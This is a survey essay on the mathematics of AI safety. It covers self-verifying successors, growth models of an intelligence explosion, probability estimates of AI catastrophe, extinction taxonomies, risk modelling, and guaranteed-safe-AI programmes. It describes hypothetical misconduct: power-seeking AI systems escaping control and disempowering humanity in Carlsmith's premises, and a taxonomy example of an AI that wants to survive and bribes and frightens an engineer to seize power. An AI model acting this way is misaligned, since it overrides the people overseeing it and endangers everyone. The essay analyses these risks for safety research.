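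Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove the action is safe, and it is deciding whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't work out every action the successor will take, so it must prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If the successor uses the same logic, the AI would have to prove its own logic reliable, which it can't do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, in 2013.

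As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* explains, such an AI can prove a successor's logic consistent only if that logic is weaker than its own. We could start with ordinary arithmetic as level 0 and build each higher level by adding the assumption that everything provable at the level below is true. An AI at level 10 can trust a successor at level 9, which can trust one at level 8, and so on. Each successor can prove less than the one before, even if it is faster, and the chain ends at level 0 after ten generations.

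There are several partial answers. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act, or limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. The original system then only has to accept particular conclusions, which is easier than trusting every judgement its successor might make. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the obstacle to three common assumptions about knowledge and belief, combined with self-referential sentences. One assumption is that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. The paper shows that several standard logics become inconsistent when they allow self-referential sentences, and proposes two others that avoid the problem.

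A developer can also give up certainty and accept a small risk of error. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) studies a gate that accepts or rejects each change a system proposes to itself. If the gate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting each unsafe change, the chance that it accepts at least one after a thousand unsafe proposals is 63%. If the error rate instead halves with every proposal, the total risk never exceeds 0.2%. But a gate that keeps getting stricter may also start to reject nearly every improvement. The paper proves that some gates can keep the total risk bounded while accepting improvements indefinitely, and that in other settings no gate can do both.

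## Could self-improving AI accelerate without limit?

How much a safety gate would have to check depends on how fast AI can improve AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

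Even if each machine designs a better one, unlimited improvement doesn't follow without a further assumption. Suppose the first improvement is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on. However long this continues, no machine will be more than 22% better than the first.

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff described a case where the gains do not fade. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI takes over the engineering. After the first doubling, the AI engineers work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years.

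Later writers tried to say what would have to be true for this to happen. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter distinguished an explosion in speed from an explosion in intelligence, and noted that intelligence may have an upper limit, as it does on his own measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) identified the central question as the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further an AI improves by applying its improved abilities to research. Yudkowsky wanted each side to write its expected returns as a formal curve that could be tested against historical evidence. Most recent work expresses these returns with an equation from the economics of innovation.

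### The growth model

Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work an AI can do on a fixed stock of chips. Let *R* be the research effort that goes into improving it. The economist Charles Jones proposed an equation of this form in 1995:

rate of increase of *A* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β).

Here δ (delta) is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, δ*R*^λ/*A*^β. With a fixed team and β = 0.6, each doubling of *A* takes 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as long as the last.

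Now suppose AI can do all the research, while the number of chips stays the same. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate becomes a constant times *A*^(λ − β), and each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if and only if λ/β, called the returns to research effort or *r*, is above 1.

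The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| λ | β | *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 0.87 | 70 months | 87 months |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 120 months | 240 months |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.15 | 242 months | 1,211 months |

In the first row, the doublings take 12 months, 10.4 months, 9.1 months and so on. This infinite series adds up to 12/(1 − 2^−0.2), or about 93 months, at which point the equation gives an infinite *A*. The middle row is ordinary exponential growth. In the last row, *A* keeps rising forever, but a millionfold improvement takes a century.

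Few people expect a real quantity to become infinite. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite systems, growth of this kind usually meets an obstacle long before then and slows into an S-curve. The equation could still predict growth well until it slows, and an increase from a thousandfold to a millionfold gain in seventeen further months would matter even if growth later levelled off.

### Estimating the returns

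We can estimate *r* from history without knowing λ or β separately. If software has improved at a steady percentage rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty, so *r* equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *R*.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published results. The central estimates are 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4 in 2025. Of the estimates for single fields, only the one for language models has an uncertainty range entirely above 1.

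*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, 2026) turns such estimates into a timetable. It averages results from three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

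The timetable is less certain than the sign of the effect. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles progress, whereas the model usually assumes that it less than doubles progress because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ and β were both half as large, *r* would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. Chan and colleagues also warn that the data measure how efficiently developers can train a model, while the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently developers can run one. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to research may be due to more chips.

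Tadepalli's more basic objection is to treating *A* as a single number, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli splits progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of that work each chip can do. If only efficiency improves, the extra AI workers must wait for people to finish the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks. An explosion requires a return above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

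Tadepalli's central estimate of the return is 3.45 for capability, well above 1, but only 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency figure is ln 2.51/ln 2.36, because the efficiency of running models has grown by a factor of about 2.51 a year and research staff by about 2.36. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from ranges meant to span the published evidence, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. The share was zero among draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and 85% among those with the fastest fifth. Tadepalli rightly doesn't treat 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen. The more useful finding is that the result depends heavily on the growth rate of efficiency, which AI companies could measure.

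### Is it happening already?

AI does only part of the research today. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether that part is already enough for progress to speed up by itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Making training about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points. If *r* is 1, their rough estimate, those 6.5 points must raise research effort by the same factor of 2.7 to sustain the pace, or about 15% per point.

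Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is probably too high, so the feedback seems too weak so far. They also think it is getting stronger, because later models have helped researchers far more than early ones.

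### When computing power is scarce

AIs that do research need chips to run their experiments as well as to run themselves. Whether this prevents an intelligence explosion depends on how easily thought can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose a laboratory has one unit of researchers and one unit of experimental computing, weighted equally, and produces one unit of research effort. If the elasticity is 2, multiplying the number of researchers by a hundred raises research effort about thirtyfold. If the elasticity is ½, the same increase raises it to only 1.98 units, and no number of researchers could raise it above 2.

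Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, prove that the threshold is an elasticity of substitution of 1 between computing and research labour. Below 1, scarce computing caps research effort, so an explosion would require new ideas to become easier to find as software improved. In that case a fixed team of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

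To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing became cheaper relative to wages. The companies bought so much more computing per employee that the estimate was 2.58, well above the threshold. But an experiment may be informative only if it is nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra thought is useless without extra experiments.

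The data are too limited to show which of these answers is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI spent nine times as much on experiments as on final training runs that year. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the error wouldn't matter, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate could be badly wrong.

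Much of the dispute is therefore about whether small experiments predict what works at large scale. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and that better researchers might extrapolate further. On the other side, some improvements pay off only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

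where *T* is training computing power. If *T* stays at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, and any further rise in *A* does nothing until someone builds more chips.

The supply of chips can grow, because better AI earns money to pay for more computing and can help design the hardware. According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson and three co-authors showed in 2026 that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate. But factories take years to build, so this process would be much slower than one that needs only new software.

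### Ord's case for doubt

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped produce the next. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that real improvement comes in rounds, because somebody has to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time.

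Ord proves that capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if two conditions hold:

- **The generation times have a finite sum.** Rounds of 1, ½, ¼, … years meet this condition. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, … years do not, even though they also shrink towards zero.
- **The improvements add up to infinity.** They need not grow, and adding the same amount in every round is enough.

If each round of self-improvement takes at least a day, for example, only about 2,800 rounds can fit into 93 months. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so the total gain is also finite. Capability could still grow faster than any exponential, as it would if every round squared it.

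Hardly anyone expected a literal infinity, so the practical importance of this argument depends on how soon a minimum generation time would start to matter. Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can take three months or more. In the example that starts with a 12-month doubling, the eleventh doubling takes three months, and *A* would have grown a thousandfold before it began. With Chan and colleagues' figures, the third doubling would have to take less than three months. Developers might keep up by shortening the runs, by improving a model after its main training or by getting several doublings from one run, but nobody knows how far any of these methods can go.

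Ord expects growth to speed up while AI shortens the rounds of improvement, settle into a fast exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off. This limit would not make the growth safe, because even a tenfold speedup in research would give society only a year to adjust to what would otherwise be a decade of progress.

He also questions what *A* measures. If *A* is the average time a system works before making a mistake, it becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, even if the system is no good at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues make the related point that AI could become extremely good at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, while its other abilities improve slowly.

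In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said an intelligence explosion was unlikely but credible. He thought much depended on whether AI progress is mostly hill climbing, in which researchers try small changes and keep whatever helps, or needs rare creative ideas. One of his examples of such an idea was connectionism, which builds intelligence from networks of simple units. He thought current models might manage the hill climbing but had not yet shown that they could produce the ideas.

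### Evidence from AI doing AI research

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This is relevant to capability in Tadepalli's sense, the share of the work that AI can do. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would take 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. Acceleration depends on how quickly the remaining share shrinks, and it fell from 99% to 74% in five months. But AI's skills are uneven. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, so the speed of a project that depends on such a task is still limited by how fast people can do it.

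The growth model also needs a figure for research effort, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend running AI for research.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a closer test of the dispute about scarce computing. It gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research problems and had a separate AI write all the code, so that only the choice and interpretation of experiments differed. Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less computing than the best expert on each problem to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

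Such efficiency acts like a larger supply of experimental chips, so it counts against the view that thought can't replace computing. But each attempt had a single chip for 40 hours, so the test can't show whether lessons from experiments of that size carry over to the largest models, the point on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ. The final scores, regardless of the computing used, have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems themselves and made them easy to score.

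The evidence on whether AI can invent new methods is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and two co-authors, in which people rated AI's research ideas highly compared with human ones. They also cite a 2026 study by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, who found weaknesses in both taste and execution when AI attempted research on its own. Both studies are relevant to the step in the growth model where AI researchers simply replace human ones in *R*. If AI can't yet produce new methods, a million copies may add much less to *R* than a million people would. The weaknesses are consistent with Ord's doubt, but Trehan and Chopra studied only four attempts.

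None of this evidence measures β, the rate at which ideas become harder to find. Even if an AI did every research task superbly, its progress would still slow if β were larger than λ. The best evidence on how β compares with λ may come from the laboratories' own growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now rising much faster than before but software efficiency is improving barely any faster, then either λ is low or β is high, and the estimates of *r* from earlier years overstated the chance of an explosion.

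## Can the probability of catastrophe be calculated?

Fast self-improvement, power-seeking and resistance to shutdown are separate uncertainties, and anyone deciding how much to worry about AI has to combine them. One method is to break a path to disaster into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities.

### Six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) applied this method to the risk that AI systems will escape human control by 2070 and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His argument concerns "APS" systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as research or strategy), make plans to reach objectives, and understand what they could do with power over people.

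| By 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Chance that every premise so far is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
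| 5. They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

These figures are degrees of belief, not measured frequencies. Carlsmith put the third premise at 40% partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment. He put the fifth at 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of ending human control, and people might react in time.

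Small changes to the factors make a large difference to the product. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8%. It is hard to see what evidence in 2021 could have shown that 40% was a better figure than 50% for the third premise. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

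In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. AI companies now sell agents that plan and act for long periods, so anyone who repeated the exercise today would probably assign higher probabilities to the first two premises. If we treat both as certain and keep the other probabilities the same, the product is 9.9%.

Carlsmith regards the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might deploy a dangerous system by accident even if deploying it didn't look attractive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The estimate also leaves out disasters in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

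### Does multiplying bias the answer?

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most an even chance of passing each. Six even chances multiply to about 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures would then have implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction market prices implied 75%.

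In *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2016) attributes errors of this kind to three habits. People don't adjust their probabilities for later stages enough when they suppose that the earlier ones have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely. He advises against using the method at all. One election is weak evidence for such a broad rule, and Yudkowsky grants that Silver's low starting estimate may have been reasonable.

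The first habit can cause a very large error. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and each of six premises is 90% likely in the dangerous world and 10% likely in the safe one. Each premise taken alone then has a probability of 50%, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. The correct answer is about half of 0.9⁶, or 27%. Once the first premise has come true, we are probably in the dangerous world, so the second has a probability of 82%. Once the first three have come true, the fourth has a probability of about 90%.

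Carlsmith knew this and meant each of his figures to be conditional on the premises before it. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks Carlsmith did not adjust the later figures enough. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gives the same six premises probabilities of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%.

That is about 13 times the original estimate, and the third and fifth premises alone account for more than a fivefold difference. On the fifth, Soares thinks few systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone. He also expects society to waste any warning it gets, as he thinks it wasted the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith replied that much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island, had provoked a strong reaction, though he was considering a higher figure for this premise.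 Comparing the factors shows which premises the two should argue about, while neither product is very informative by itself.

Soares also points out that someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will give each premise about 50%, which yields 12.5% for three premises and 1.6% for six. He finds it suspicious that 5% lies between these figures. This seems a weak argument, because someone with good reasons for middling probabilities would get similar figures. His own estimates are better evidence, since he got 77% with a three-premise version, eight percentage points more than with six.

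Lists of alternatives have the opposite bias. If there are ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and each has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 40%. If the correct figure for each is 1%, the chance of at least one is under 10%. An author who keeps adding ways, and is unwilling to give any of them a probability as low as 0.1%, can make a catastrophe look almost certain.

The same bias can favour survival. Carlsmith restated his argument as six ways to avoid catastrophe, any one of which would be enough, and got about a 95% chance of survival. Soares did not find this reassuring, because six even chances of escape would give a 98% chance of survival. He suggested comparing the argument with a list of things that must all go right. For example, survival might require at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture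 (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance. Carlsmith objected that we might survive even if not all three conditions were met. If the chance of surviving in that case were 30%, the total would rise to 46%.

He also argued that some events do require many things to happen. Being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after winning the lottery, is as unlikely as multiplying the probabilities suggests. This seems right, and it means that no rule about the number of premises can correct the bias. Instead, we have to identify the cause the premises share and make it a separate premise.

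### Five kinds of extinction

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI could lead to the killing of all or nearly all humans, but does not estimate how likely any of them is. It divides them first by whether anyone intended to kill and then, if someone did, by who.

| Who intends to kill | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots dominate the economy and politics, farmland gives way to solar panels, and people starve |
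| A state | Drone fleets answer each border violation automatically with a bigger attack, until the war is global |
| Another institution | A robotics company under attack from governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its staff |
| Individuals | Terrorists practise a worldwide attack in a simulator until the plan works |
| An AI system | An AI that wants to survive bribes and frightens an engineer into handing over a more general system, and the two seize power |

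A scenario that fits more than one row belongs in the first one it fits. If the aim was to kill only some people but nearly everyone dies, the scenario still counts as intentional.

Even without probabilities, the list can show what a safety plan leaves out. An AI that always accepted shutdown would help with the last row, but it would not stop terrorists who controlled it. Critch and Tsimerman say that each kind of extinction calls for different preventive measures, which they leave to others. They wrote the examples mainly to answer people who can't imagine how AI could kill everyone.

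It is easy to make a list complete, since every killing is either intended or not. But we can't use a complete list to decide which row deserves the most effort. We can't use the stories either, because each detail that makes a story easier to picture also makes that exact story less likely.

If we assigned probabilities to the rows, their order would affect the results. A war that an AI tricked a state into starting would count under states, so the last row would understate the danger from AI systems with aims of their own. We also couldn't simply put Carlsmith's 5% in that row, because his estimate includes futures in which people survive without power.

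### What the two sides disagree about

In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the source of such disagreements by analysing interviews from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. They had language models reconstruct each guest's argument about AI, including unstated premises, and label every premise as a present fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value. The models then compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones by other speakers, and labelled a disagreement a root if it would remain after the others were settled.

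In one comparison, Yann LeCun thinks catastrophic risks are manageable because AI will develop gradually and people will find countermeasures. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that keeping a superintelligence under control forever is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. The models found three roots:

- Will AI improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Could many good AI systems make a catastrophic failure recoverable?
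- Does the history of countermeasures tell us anything about disasters that allow no second chance?

Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, so their values are not the problem.

In the models' analysis, causal beliefs made up 40% of the roots of disagreement about existential risk, forecasts 26%, present facts 19%, values 11% and definitions about 4%. Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where they accounted for about a third of the disagreements.

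The small share for definitions suggests that clearer wording may not end the debate. But speakers often leave their definitions unstated, so the models had to infer many of them and may have missed others. The 9,182 pairs of arguments that Koçak and colleagues compared also came from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, and podcast guests are not a random sample of experts.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI worked together for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it. According to Koçak and colleagues, adversarial collaboration on AI risk produced little agreement but traced the dispute to questions about causal models and forecasts. Evidence can in principle settle such questions, which also underlie the third, fourth and fifth premises in the table.

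### Models of smaller disasters

Engineers have calculated the risk of rare disasters for decades. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a nuclear accident by breaking the accident down into valve failures, pump failures and human errors. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers of the most advanced AI models should now use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling, but the code doesn't define these methods.

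*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), published by the nonprofit SaferAI, draws on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what those methods should be. It deals mainly with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and covers only part of the risk of losing control of AI. It compares two approaches.

One method starts from a scenario. Suppose criminals attempt a certain cyberattack 100 times a year, and each success does $10 million of damage. The attack has three steps, with success rates of 50%, 40% and 10%, so 2% of attempts succeed and the expected damage is $20 million a year. If a new AI model raises the last success rate to 30%, the expected damage triples to $60 million.

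The baseline comes from past attacks. Experts look at the AI model's test scores and estimate how much it would help with each step of an attack. Modellers turn the estimates for each step into a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate from 0 to 1 is. A computer then draws one value from every curve and calculates the damage. Repeating this many times, which is called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a range of possible damage.

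The second approach uses a Bayesian network, a graph with arrows from each variable to those it influences, to estimate whether a risk has crossed a threshold that should trigger, say, a pause in deployment. The network can represent how a later step depends on an earlier one. But a variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a separate probability for each of 1,024 combinations. The arrows also can't form a loop, so the basic version can't show attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

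Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which repeats the mistake in the example of the dangerous and safe worlds. An AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling such links is laborious, since ten inputs have 45 pairs and somebody has to guess another number for each link.

It is also unclear who should make these guesses. Few people understand both AI and, for example, criminal hacking. Superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record of prediction, may lack the technical knowledge. Language models playing experts cost little to use, and Jackson and colleagues cite work in which the models' estimates correlated highly with those of human experts or with known answers. But estimates that were all ten times too high would correlate perfectly with the right ones. Relying on language models to estimate the danger of language models is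 also somewhat circular. The paper recommends using the models only within a structured process, such as the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see the group's answers and revise their own.

Workshop participants largely agreed that the field needs several models of each risk. Weather forecasters average their models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. Models of AI catastrophe have no such record, so it is hard to see how to weight them. Agreement between models can still be useful. If two models give damage estimates that differ tenfold but the same defence ranks first in both, a government can fund that defence.

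Testing is the hardest problem. Insurers can compare a flood model with past floods, but no AI catastrophe has happened, and the models are meant to help prevent one. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. For example, novice hackers could attempt a task with and without AI in a randomised trial, to check one of the estimated success rates. Modellers can also vary an input to see how much the result changes. This identifies the estimates that matter most but doesn't test their accuracy.

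Models that estimate the probability of catastrophe cover only the scenarios somebody thought to include, which makes many of their results effectively lower bounds. A lower bound can help a government choose between defences, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release.

### Eight million expected lives

Gowers mentions a calculation that seems to avoid most of these difficulties. He is on the scientific advisory panel of Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute, and writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That is a thousandth of the world's population of more than eight billion. The calculation requires only the size of the reduction, not the total risk.

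The sum has several assumptions behind it:

- The 0.1% is a percentage point, as in a fall from 5% to 4.9%. If it meant a thousandth of a 5% risk, the figure would be about 400,000 lives.
- A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving everyone is worth as much as saving eight million people for certain. Some people would prefer the certainty.
- Only people alive now count, and a death counts the same whether it would come next year or in forty years. Including future generations would make the figure far larger.
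- The work does no harm. If it had a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 points and a 40% chance of raising it by as much, the expected gain would fall to about 1.6 million lives.

The calculation also leaves out what else the same people could do. Gowers reports that Tsimerman himself thinks something like an international treaty to slow AI development would do far more for safety, especially in the short term. Few mathematicians could negotiate a treaty, so this isn't a reason for them to do nothing. But the figure of eight million lives is not by itself a reason to choose one kind of work over another.

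The 0.1% is a supposition, and Gowers is open about how uncertain he is of the whole subject, but the six premises show what would make it true. If mathematical research helps only by making safe systems easier to build, it lowers the probability of the third premise. That probability would have to fall from 40% to about 39.2% with Carlsmith's original figures, or from 90% to just under 89.9% with Soares's. Either change would be far too small to detect, so the case for the work depends on reasons to think that this kind of research would help.

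## Do the theorems apply to the AI systems being built?

The most capable AI systems today are large neural networks, and hardly any of the theorems described so far are about networks of that size. Some researchers who want to make AI safer with mathematics study ideal agents and hope that the ideas will carry over to real systems. Others try to prove something about a network's training, its surroundings or the software it writes, rather than about the network itself.

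### MIRI's theory of ideal agents

MIRI chose its research problems by asking what it still couldn't solve if the challenge were much simpler. Its main example is a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible.

With unlimited computing power, we know roughly how to maximise a reward, as AIXI does. But AIXI uses only the observations and rewards that each hypothesis about the world predicts. A program designed to make diamonds would have to identify the carbon atoms in its model of the world that have four carbon neighbours. It would also have to keep the same goal after replacing a theory of atoms with a theory of protons, neutrons and electrons. MIRI did not know how to write such a program, even with unlimited computing power.

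MIRI's best precedent is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly if it had time to search every continuation. Nobody runs that full search, but practical programs use the concepts behind it. MIRI also cites Kolmogorov's axioms, a weaker precedent because people had calculated with probabilities for centuries without them. Even the chess precedent is not very encouraging if superintelligence is only a few years away, because Deep Blue beat the world champion nearly half a century after Shannon's paper.

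MIRI itself came to think that time was short. In 2013 it made this research, which it called Agent Foundations, its focus, and from 2017 to 2020 it moved towards more engineering-heavy work. MIRI (2024) then put policy and communications first, because it thought alignment research was "very unlikely" to advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Later that year it closed the Agent Foundations team, as Abram Demski (2024), one of its researchers, recounts in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. MIRI praised the team's work but doubted that it would produce significant results in time. MIRI's staff now work on proposals such as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

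The closure counts against the hope that theory of this kind will be developed before the systems it is meant for. It doesn't show that the research was mistaken. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, one employee said that many of the team's ideas had become foundational to how people discuss agency in AI.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes guarantees about a particular AI system in a particular setting. Each guarantee needs three things:

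- **A world model** describes how the system and its surroundings behave.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it need not be complete. Where feasible, it should also allow for more than could really happen, so that any error is on the side of caution.

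Suppose a warehouse robot must never drive into anything. In the world model, only the robot moves. It travels at up to 2 metres per second, takes at most 0.2 seconds to react, and then slows by at least 2 metres per second every second. From full speed, it travels up to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 metres before it reacts and 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre while it brakes, or 1.4 metres in total. If it brakes whenever an obstacle is 1.5 metres ahead, it will always stop in time. This short proof covers every combination of speed, delay and braking that the model allows.

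One night a pipe leaks, and on the wet floor the robot slows by only 1 metre per second every second. It now needs 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 metres to stop, so it hits a shelf at about 1.3 metres per second. The theorem is still true, but water on the floor was not part of its model.

The designers could change the model to allow for wet floors. The robot could then keep its 1.5-metre rule if it never went faster than 1.5 metres per second. But it would still hit someone who stepped out half a metre ahead of it. If the designers also allowed for obstacles that could appear anywhere at any moment, they could certify only a robot that never moved.

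A limit on probability has the same weakness. Suppose a proof shows that, if the model is right, the chance of a collision is at most one in a million per shift. If an event that the model omits also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each shift, the designers can only conclude that the chance of a collision is at most about one in a thousand, and a better proof would hardly change that figure.

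### ARIA's change of plan

Dalrymple was the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, from 2024, was to show that the most advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

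AI then improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. He stopped an £18 million competition to develop specialised machine learning for the programme because he now expected many of the capabilities it needed to arrive anyway, as he explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA later cancelled the next round of physical applications too. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

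Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, who stays on as an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme, due to end in late 2027, now builds open-source tools that help AI agents write software with proofs, and its first application is cybersecurity. ARIA is inviting teams to build security-critical components in eight-week sprints, while a separate team tries to break each component.

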